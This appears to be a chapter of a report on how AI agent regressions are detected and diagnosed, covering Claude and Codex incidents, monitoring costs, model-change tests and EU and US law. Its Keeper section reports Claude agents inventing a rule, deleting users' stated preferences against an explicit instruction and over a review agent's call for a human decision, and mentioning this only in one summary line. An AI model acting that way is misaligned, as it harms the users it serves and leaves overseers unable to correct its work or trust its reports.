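A company can also reverse a change before it understands the fault. In late August, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August, after an upgrade to the software that serves the model. It said it had gone back to the earlier version. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found this notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. The dates match those of the misconfigured servers. If it was the same fault, Anthropic fixed it for Opus 4.1 users in under three days, but Sonnet 4 users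 waited until 2 September.

In its incident notices, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported two resolved bugs on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, after more user reports. It published the full account on 17 September, 43 days after the routing error began. By then it had added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and written evaluations that better distinguished working servers from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, where they could catch a routing error.

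### A search for one cause in Codex

Users of OpenAI's Codex made similar complaints after the GPT-5-Codex model launched on 15 September 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the rest of the Codex team (2025) reported that neither their own use of the agent nor their main product metrics showed a decline. The team decided to investigate anyway and announced a plan on 24 October, more than five weeks after the launch.

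The next day, OpenAI released a feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation through its systems to the machine that had run the model. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. All OpenAI staff switched to the same setup as customers. Engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on for some users, so that fewer things could differ between sessions. A small group then spent Monday to Friday thinking of possible causes and testing them one at a time.

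OpenAI found several small problems. Evaluations on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines. This finding had some support from a statistical model that related users' hourly retention to hardware, software version, time of day and other features, and OpenAI removed those machines. Engineers also found that performance fell with each compaction, when the agent summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. More and more sessions were using compaction, so average results could decline even if the model stayed the same.

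Another bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, for example from English to Korean. It came from the method OpenAI used to force outputs into a fixed format, and it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. A Claude user saw a similar symptom, Thai characters in an English answer, but a server misconfiguration caused it. Neither company could have identified the right fix from the symptom alone.

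Complaints about speed were harder to match with the measurements. Users said tasks took much longer, while OpenAI's figures for response time had improved. In some of the conversations users reported, engineers saw the model retrying a task with longer and longer time limits. The team had been tracking the speed of each response, which could be fast even when the whole task was slow.

Engineers also ruled out several possible causes. They reread more than 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and its models, and compared the exact tokens that reached the model over several months. They found two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, which made no difference. Evaluations ruled out two months of prompt changes and the web search option.

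Tibo's team concluded that no single large fault explained the complaints, and that they probably came from several smaller faults combined with changes in how people used the agent. This is plausible, but the account gives almost no effect sizes and doesn't say whether complaints fell after the repairs. The faults may explain most of the reported decline, or users may mainly have been noticing the limits of a tool they had begun to use for harder work. OpenAI turned the temporary group into a permanent team.

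### Three changes to Claude Code

The spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code began in early March. Anthropic started investigating that month but again found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. On 23 April it attributed the problems to three changes in the harness; the model weights had not changed.

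On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the agent sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced the bug that discarded earlier reasoning in any session resumed after an idle hour, and fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the line on 20 April.

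The overlap explains why users' reports were so inconsistent.

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower effort | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower effort, lost reasoning | The same users, and anyone who came back to a session after an hour |
| 7 to 9 April | Lost reasoning | Only users who came back to a session after an hour |
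| 10 to 15 April | None of the three | Nobody |
| 16 to 19 April | Length limit | All users of Claude Code, including those on the new Opus 4.7 |

A user who had set the effort to high and always finished a session in one sitting would have noticed nothing until 16 April. That user would probably have blamed Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released the same day. Someone who added up the complaints would have seen a slow general decline, though none of the three faults was gradual. Complaints also kept circulating after repairs. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from heavy users. By then Anthropic had repaired two of the faults and had not yet introduced the third.

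Each change got past the tests for a different reason. Anthropic measured the effect of lower effort before the release and found slightly worse results but much shorter waits. It announced the change in a message inside the program. Its engineers therefore knew the cause from the first day, but they underestimated how much the change would matter to users. Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default.

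The bug that discarded reasoning only appeared in sessions left idle for more than an hour. A test that runs from start to finish in ten minutes never leaves a session idle, so running it more times would not have exposed the bug. More runs would have helped Anthropic in 2025, when the routing error had only a tiny effect on the average. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from staff. One affected how messages queued on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

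Anthropic believes the same bug also made some users reach their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic normally stores the processed form of a conversation so that the next request costs less. Because the bug kept altering the conversation, the stored form no longer matched and the model had to process the text again. An investigator who sorted the complaints by topic would have separated those about forgetfulness from those about usage limits.

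The length limit had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found its effect by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the difference on a broader set of evaluations. On one of them, the length limit lowered results by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Detecting a drop this small in a success rate, such as from 80% to 77%, takes about 1,500 runs with the line and 1,500 without it.

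Testing many lines also produces false findings. If engineers try 20 lines on five evaluations, two or three of the 100 comparisons will look clearly worse by chance. Anthropic doesn't say how many lines, evaluations or runs it used. The drop is more credible because it appeared with two models, though Anthropic adds that the line was harmful in combination with other prompt changes.

Some users doubted that the repair was complete. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one Reddit user found instructions to be brief still in the prompt after Anthropic had removed the line, and got better results by countering them. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression of improvement is weak evidence. Other Reddit users pointed out that Claude Code sometimes hands tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and shows this only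 in its detailed logs, which Anthropic's account doesn't cover. One added that a person at the keyboard notices a drop in quality, but an automated pipeline may carry on for several tasks before anyone does.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, that every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and that changes that might make the agent less capable will reach users gradually. Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the code that contained the reasoning bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but missed it with Opus 4.6.

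### An outside analysis of 6,852 sessions

One group of users had already tried to find the cause from outside Anthropic. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), published on GitHub, analyses 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. LeadDev attributes the widely circulated findings to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text, which ends with a plea for Anthropic to restore the model's ability to think.

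The most useful measure in the analysis was the number of files the agent read for each file it edited, which fell from 6.6 in the two weeks ending 12 February to 2.0 in mid-March. Over the same period, the share of edits made to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. Users interrupted the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls at first and 11.4 times by the end. These measurements did not require access to Anthropic's systems, and they all suggested that the agent had become hastier.

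Another figure is much weaker evidence. The users had written a script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" and made the agent keep working. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But they wrote it because of the trouble and added each phrase after a particular incident, so we can learn little about the agent's earlier behaviour from the count of zero.

The analysis attributed the decline to a loss of reasoning, which it linked to a change that hid the model's reasoning from the stored session files. The share of reasoning that was hidden rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 100% on 12 March, and users reported the decline on 8 March, as that share passed half. The analysis suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy and had hidden the text so that customers couldn't see this.

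In the discussion thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on 6 April that the change affected only the display and that the model reasoned as much as before. If so, an analysis of stored files would find no reasoning even where the model had reasoned a lot.

The analysis partly addressed this by estimating the length of hidden reasoning from a signature that remains in the file. Where the reasoning was visible, its length had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the signature. But these estimates count against the explanation built on them. The typical length fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, before Anthropic had hidden any reasoning. It was about 560 in the first days of March and 600 after all the reasoning was hidden. Hiding the reasoning made no visible difference to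 its length.

Cherny gave two other reasons for the shorter reasoning. On 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort. Cherny still defended the lower default as the best compromise for most users, but Anthropic withdrew it for everyone the next day. The analysis was right that the agent had got worse and that reduced reasoning was involved, but wrong about the mechanism.

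Some of the decline remains unexplained. The number of files read per edit fell most sharply before 4 March, and none of the three changes in Anthropic's later account had happened by then. It dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first and second weeks of the data, within the period the analysis treats as good. The February release may account for part of this, but the analysis's author said in the thread that the sessions had run at maximum effort with the February setting switched off. If so, neither of Cherny's reasons would apply.

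The users' own work had also changed. In February they ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March they ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. Their prompts rose only slightly, from 5,608 in February to 5,701 in March, but requests to the model rose about 80-fold. The analysis attributes part of this rise to the expansion and the rest to wasted work, but has no way to separate the two. Running the same tasks several times at high and at medium effort, on an unchanged copy of the code, would have separated them.

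Others in the thread had noticed nothing wrong. Several of them worked in small steps and asked for a plan first, which would make up for an agent that read too little. One pointed to an outside tracker of Claude Code's benchmark results that showed no problem, but this doesn't contradict the complaints, because a benchmark of short, well-defined tasks could easily miss faults that appeared in long sessions.

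Users lost some trust while they waited for an explanation. Some told Fortune that the company's earlier responses had left them feeling "gaslit".

### Reports since June 2026

More recent reports contain less detail. In late June 2026, Codex users on the $200 plan complained that they were reaching their usage limits unusually fast. Their charts showed sudden jumps, and people suspected model changes or the helper agents that Codex starts. According to ASCII.jp's *Codexで使用制限にすぐ到達する問題 OpenAIが緊急調査* (2026), OpenAI's team spent a Sunday searching logs for the cause but had not found it when the article appeared.

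In July, OpenAI acknowledged that some existing multi-agent workflows had got worse after it released GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, its new workspace for agents. Staff had spent 24 hours reading feedback, analysing usage and talking to users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. OpenAI reset usage limits twice in a day and promised an update the following week, but did not say in its statement why the workflows had got worse.

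The matchmaking company Keeper traced a fault in more detail, though the case is contested and rests mainly on its founder's posts. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) recounts that Claude agents had written code that ignored members' stated preferences about skin tone. The founder, Jake Kozloski, learned of it in late November, after other developers had accused Claude of sabotaging their work. He asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon to check Keeper's code for sabotage. Asking a model to look for sabotage makes it more likely to report some, so the audit is poor evidence that the fault was intentional.

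The company's records are better evidence of what happened. An engineer reconstructed the history from the agents' logs, chat messages and code changes. On 20 October, Keeper's head of machine learning told Claude to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, one helper agent had shelved ethnicity as a protected trait and another had added skin tone. On 22 October, a review agent recommended that a human decide, but the agent repairing the code deleted the preferences anyway. A month later, an agent on a new task copied the rule.

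About 6.5% of the Keeper members who had described the looks they wanted lost all of those preferences, and nobody at the company noticed for about five weeks. The losses included harmless preferences, such as blue eyes, if the same sentence mentioned skin tone. On 19 November, Claude had recorded that one in seven sampled members had no usable preferences left. Claude had also told an engineer about the deletion on the day it happened and mentioned it in one line of the summary for reviewers. Kozloski says that only an automated reviewer read every line, at a company that releases about a million lines of code a week.

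Checking the finished code against the instruction from the head of machine learning would have exposed the fault in October. The records show which agent added the rule and when, but not why. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed "overcaution", a tendency for the model to become too attached to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. His explanation fits the sequence of events, but he published no test of it. Keeper began restoring the lost preferences.

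### What raised the alarm

| Incident | First alarm | What identified the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude server faults, 2025 | User complaints | Users' examples and, for the compiler bug, a short program that reproduced it |
| Codex, 2025 | User complaints | No single cause; evaluations and traced user reports found several small ones |
| Claude Code, lower effort | User complaints | Anthropic already knew of the change, and complaints showed how much it mattered |
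| Claude Code, lost reasoning | User complaints | More than a week of attempts to reproduce the fault |
| Claude Code, length limit | Wider tests during the inquiry into earlier complaints | Removing prompt lines |
| Keeper, 2026 | An audit prompted by other developers' posts | Agents' logs, chat messages and code history |

User complaints about outcomes came first in most of these cases, as they did with OpenAI's goblins, which supports Ewaschuk's advice to watch what users experience. The companies' own scores were much less useful for detecting the regressions. To find the cause, engineers usually needed records of which version or machine had handled a request, or an experiment that changed one thing at a time.

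These published cases are a selected sample. Companies tend to write about a fault when many customers have complained and engineers have found something to report. They seldom write about faults that an evaluation catches before release, and they can't write about faults nobody notices. Outsiders know about the pre-release decline in micro1's interviewing agent only because Zhang and Esposito were studying the company's reviews. Unfounded complaints are missing too. The cases therefore can't show how often evaluations work or how often complaints are right. To estimate either, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to publish how many releases their tests stopped and how many waves of complaints were unfounded.

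## What each kind of monitoring costs and who can do it

A company with a limited budget has to divide it between measuring its agent and keeping provenance records that could explain a bad measurement. Some people would spend most of the money on measuring outcomes, as Google advises for websites, while others argue that without provenance records engineers can only guess at the cause of an alarm. The company could compare the two by working out what it would do differently with each kind of information and how much money that would save.

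### How often to evaluate

Evaluating too often wastes money on reviewers, while evaluating too seldom leaves the company acting on old results. Zhang and Esposito balance these costs in a model. Suppose the refund shop scores a batch of conversations every $h$ weeks and pays $c$ dollars for each batch, or $c/h$ a week. Between batches the agent drifts, and the variance of its drift over one week is $q$. The shop's uncertainty about the agent therefore grows from almost nothing just after a batch to $qh$ just before the next, and averages $qh/2$. A loss weight, $k$, converts this variance into the dollars that the shop loses each week by acting on an outdated estimate. The weekly cost is then roughly

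$$\frac{c}{h} + \frac{kqh}{2}$$

With a longer interval, the batches cost less per week but the loss grows. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{kq}}$$

Suppose a batch costs $600 and $k$ is 2,000. An estimate that is wrong by 0.2 standard deviations costs the shop $2{,}000 \times 0.2^2 = 80$ dollars a week, for example because engineers leave a fault alone or rebuild something that works. If the shop uses 0.0074 for $q$, the estimate for micro1's interviewing agent, the best interval is $\sqrt{1{,}200/14.8}$, or about nine weeks. The table gives the weekly costs, rounded to the dollar.

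| Weeks between batches | Batches | Loss from old results | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $7 | $607 |
| 4 | $150 | $30 | $180 |
| 9 | $67 | $67 | $133 |
| 20 | $30 | $148 | $178 |

If the drift variance were four times as large, the best interval would halve to four and a half weeks. Given the plausible range for micro1's drift, the shop's best interval could be anywhere from four to 19 weeks. A moderate error in the interval matters little, since evaluating every four weeks or every 20 costs only about a third more than evaluating every nine.

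The square-root formula holds when the batch's sampling error is small beside the drift that accumulates over the interval. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance between conversations and $n$ the number in a batch, $\sigma^2/n$ must be much smaller than $qh$. With the spread that Zhang and Esposito found between interviews, a batch of 150 gives 0.005 against 0.067, which is small enough. With a batch of 20 it is 0.04, and the shop should use the full model, which adds $k$ times the uncertainty that remains just after a batch:

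$$P_0 = \frac{\sqrt{(qh)^2 + 4qh\,\sigma^2/n} - qh}{2}$$

The best interval is then about eight weeks instead of nine. The model also assumes that the loss grows with the square of the error and that engineers can adjust repairs freely. Real repairs cost money and take engineers' time from other work, so Zhang and Esposito call the model a monitoring rule. They also point out that continuous evaluation makes sense only if batches cost almost nothing or the agent drifts extremely fast.

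For $q$, a company should use only the movement that its change log doesn't explain, because it knows when it deploys changes and can evaluate right after them. If the shop kept the model version fixed and logged every setting, and this cut its unexplained variance to a quarter of its current level, it could evaluate every 18 weeks and save about $67 a week, or $3,500 a year, before the cost of evaluating after logged changes.

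Even with a complete log, the latest test results eventually go out of date. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with memory changes from one week to the next, even without a declared update. They suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming who is responsible for renewing it.

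### What knowing the cause is worth

A measurement has no value if the company would do the same thing whatever the result. If engineers have no time for repairs, or have already set their schedule, the agent fails just as often with evaluation as without it, and the company has still paid for the evaluation batches.

Zhang and Esposito illustrate this with two possible faults, exactly one of which is real. The real one costs the company 10 units, and each repair costs 1.

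| Repairs engineers have time for | Expected gain without knowing the fault | Gain when they know it | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Knowing what the fault is is most useful to a team that can make some repairs but not all of them. At micro1, reviewers reported findings about every two weeks, while engineers changed the live agent three times in five months, so the team may have been shorter of time for repairs than of information.

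The value of knowing a cause can be estimated in the same way. Suppose the refund agent's score falls and there are four equally likely causes, each with its own repair. If the shop tries the repairs one at a time, it needs $(1+2+3+4)/4 = 2.5$ tries on average. If it knows the cause, it needs only one, which saves 1.5 tries. If each try takes a week and $500 of engineers' time, and the fault costs $1,000 a week while it lasts, knowing the cause is worth $1.5 \times 1{,}500 = 2{,}250$ dollars per incident. A shop with four such incidents a year could justify spending up to $9,000 a year on records that always identified the cause.

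Records seldom identify the cause with certainty. If an investigator picks the right one of four possible causes with probability $a$, and the shop tries that repair first and then the others in random order, the expected number of tries is $3 - 2a$. At 50% accuracy that is two tries instead of 2.5, which saves $750. An investigation is worth even less when the shop already has good circumstantial evidence. If the score falls an hour after a deploy, the shop might give the deploy a 70% chance of being the cause and the other three causes 10% each. It would then need 1.6 tries on average without any investigation. A dated list of changes is cheap, and in cases like this it provides most of the benefit of full traces.

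Sometimes one repair works whatever the cause, so the shop can choose it without knowing the cause. For example, it can go back to last month's prompt, harness and model all at once. This is a strong argument for spending on measuring outcomes first, but it depends on the shop being able to restore the earlier conditions. The vendor may have retired the old model, or the customers may have changed. If the judge is at fault, the shop would be undoing a healthy release. A full reversal also removes any improvements made since, and it can't recover money already paid to the wrong person.

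### Outcomes and records compared

| | Watching outcomes and behaviour | Recording versions, settings and traces |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen faults | Catches any fault that moves a measure | Alerts only on changes that somebody chose to record, though traces help afterwards |
| Speed | Slow for small faults, which need many cases to stand out | Immediate for a changed file, sometimes before any harm |
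| False alarms | Few, with a few well-chosen measures | Many, because most changes are harmless |
| Storage | Small | Larger, especially if software saves every request whole |
| Privacy | Scores can outlive customers' names and messages | Traces contain messages, addresses and orders |
| Upkeep | Test sets, judges and thresholds go out of date | Each new tool needs logging, and separate logs need joining |

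At 100 refunds a day, the shop would need about 15 days of requests to confirm that its success rate had fallen from 80% to 77%, while a program can compare the live prompt with the approved one in seconds. But most prompt edits do no harm, so paging an engineer for each one would bring back the false alarms that Ewaschuk warns about.

Storing traces is cheap. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, which is about 400 kilobytes at roughly four characters a token. Even if each of the shop's 100 daily refunds produced that much, a year of traces would take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The total is larger if the software saves each request to the model in full, because every request repeats the conversation so far. If a conversation grows evenly over 100 calls, the saved requests contain about 50 times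 as much text as the final conversation.

Setting up the recording needn't be expensive either. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) describes a proxy, a program that relays requests from the harness to the vendor. It stores each request, the response, the tool calls and the token use without changing the agent's prompts, tools or control loop. It can capture the model's reasoning only to the extent that the vendor reveals it.

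Reading the traces costs more than keeping them. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), a language model that examined every step an agent took used 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, plus 2,300 to 3,400 to set up each trajectory. About 90% of these were input tokens. A refund with 12 steps would take 46,000 to 60,000 tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, the prices Chauvin and colleagues use for GPT-4.1, the monitor would cost the shop about 20 cents a refund, or $6,500 to $8,500 a year. Checking one refund in ten would cut the bill to a tenth, but the monitor would miss nine in ten of the rare failures. An ordinary program can check a fixed rule, such as the $100 cap, on every refund for almost nothing, which is a good reason to write such rules down.

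The cost of upkeep is harder to estimate. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five cooperating agents that help run computer systems. Their traces link a wrong answer to the routing decision, tool call or model call that produced it. But each agent writes its own log, so to follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent it reached. Passing a shared identifier with the request would avoid this.

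Practitioners describe similar obstacles in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards agency. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that logs were fragmented, that monitoring long agent tasks cost too much, and that it was hard to review logs without invading users' privacy. They also disliked automatic surveys, because people ignore them or answer only when unhappy. The report lists the best frequency for monitoring as an open question.

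The shop can ease the conflict with privacy by keeping scores for years but most traces for only weeks. It would still need to keep a few hundred old traces, with names removed, so that a new judge can grade them.

### What the vendor sees and what its customer sees

The shop and its vendor each hold part of the evidence.

| Evidence | The vendor | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | Yes | No |
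| Model weights | Yes | Only if it runs an open-weight model itself |
| Servers, and the version behind an alias | Yes | Only through tests from outside |
| Prompt, harness and tools | Only the text that reaches the model | Yes |
| Accounts and customers' complaints | Only what the shop sends or passes on | Yes |
| Similar trouble at other companies | Yes, if they report it | Rarely |

Suppose the agent begins to overpay after the vendor updates its model. The shop sees the wrong payments and the vendor sees the update, but neither has a record of both. Rao and colleagues cite earlier findings that developers don't know how their models are used unless the companies deploying them monitor usage and share what they learn. Sharing can be difficult because logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid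 sharing.

The shop can still make a joint investigation easier by storing the time of each request and any identifier the vendor attached to the response. The vendor could then find the server involved without receiving the customer's messages again. Finding some causes would still require the vendor's help. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team with no access to the data failed.

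The shop's simplest protection against a silent model update is to use a dated version, a model name tied to one release, instead of an alias. The shop can then test a newer version before switching to it. But even without retraining, a version can behave differently when the servers running it change, as happened at Anthropic in 2025, and vendors eventually withdraw old versions.

For the parts the shop controls, AWS recommends reviewing prompt edits the same way as code changes, with a written reason, a sign-off and a log of who made each one. A typical problem is a guardrail that somebody relaxed during an incident and never restored. AWS recommends its own paid services for much of this, but a small shop could do most of it with version control and a short script.

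### Detecting a silent change of model

A customer can also test the vendor's model from outside, for instance with the single-letter prompt that Chauvin and colleagues use. To compare two periods, they average the log probability of each likely first token $i$, which gives $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ in the earlier period and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ in the later one. With $m$ tokens, the test score is

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

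The software allows for normal variation between calls by shuffling the answers between the two periods many times and recomputing $S$ each time. If the original $S$ is larger than nearly all the shuffled values, the model or the system that serves it has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the test on 290 deliberately altered copies of five small open models. It gave an altered copy a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With hourly testing, this single-letter test would cost $0.14 a year. Repeating 100 algebra questions achieved 87.8% and would cost $332 a year, while comparing longer answers achieved 67% and would cost $146.

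The researchers saw suspected changes on live services at a rate of nearly 0.9 per endpoint a year. All but three of these affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the most stability. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

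*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output, so it works on the many endpoints that don't return probabilities. It searches for prompts where the two most likely first tokens have nearly equal probability. Suppose their log probabilities differ by 0.01. At temperature 1 the model chooses the leading token just over half the time. At temperature 0.01 the odds become $e^{0.01/0.01} \approx 2.7$ to 1, so it chooses that token 73% of the time. If a tiny change to the model puts the other token 0.01 ahead, the share drops to 27%, and a few dozen requests would be enough to detect the change. The method detected changes about as well as tests that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

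A customer may also want to know whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a provider's answers with those of an authentic copy running on the tester's own machines. The queries are hard to recognise as tests, so a dishonest provider can't easily send only those to the real model. The tester needs the model's weights, so the method doesn't work for closed models such as Claude. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a tool that told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight queries, but also a study that found software tests unreliable at detecting subtle substitutions.

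Since none of these tests shows whether a change did harm, it makes sense for an alarm to trigger an evaluation batch instead of paging an engineer. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues observed, and $600 a batch, this would cost about $520 a year for one endpoint, and the team could then run its routine batches less often.

### What the law requires

European law has the most extensive record-keeping requirements. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to log events automatically (Article 12), and companies that supply or use them to keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as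 medical devices.

The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that interviews job applicants in the EU probably would be, because the listed areas include recruitment (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. Companies may argue over whether a new model counts as a significant change, and a company without a change log would struggle to show what it had altered.

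Suppliers of high-risk systems must also collect and analyse performance data after release (Article 72) and report serious incidents, such as deaths (Article 73). Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists both duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. The postponement does not cover these articles, but it covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is doubtful how much force the duties have yet. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

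The delay did not cover the reporting duties on the largest general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new regulation also allows the EU's AI Office to order companies under its supervision to give access to their AI systems, explain them and retain data. The office may therefore obtain records that a vendor's customers never see.

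California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. Both laws concern severe dangers, so a vendor whose update made refund agents less accurate would not have to report it. Neither law applies to the shop using the agents. The NIST report surveys problems and creates no duties.

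These rules require suppliers to report an incident before they have to explain it. Under the AI Act, a supplier must report once it has established that its system caused the harm or that this is reasonably likely, and in most cases within 15 days of learning of the incident. It must then investigate and take corrective action, but it can file the report without knowing whether the model, the prompt or a tool was at fault. California asks for the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and a short description.

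Pan and colleagues point out that incident accounts can't show how often systems fail unless they also state how much the systems were used. Ten wrong refunds would be alarming out of 1,000 but an excellent record out of ten million.
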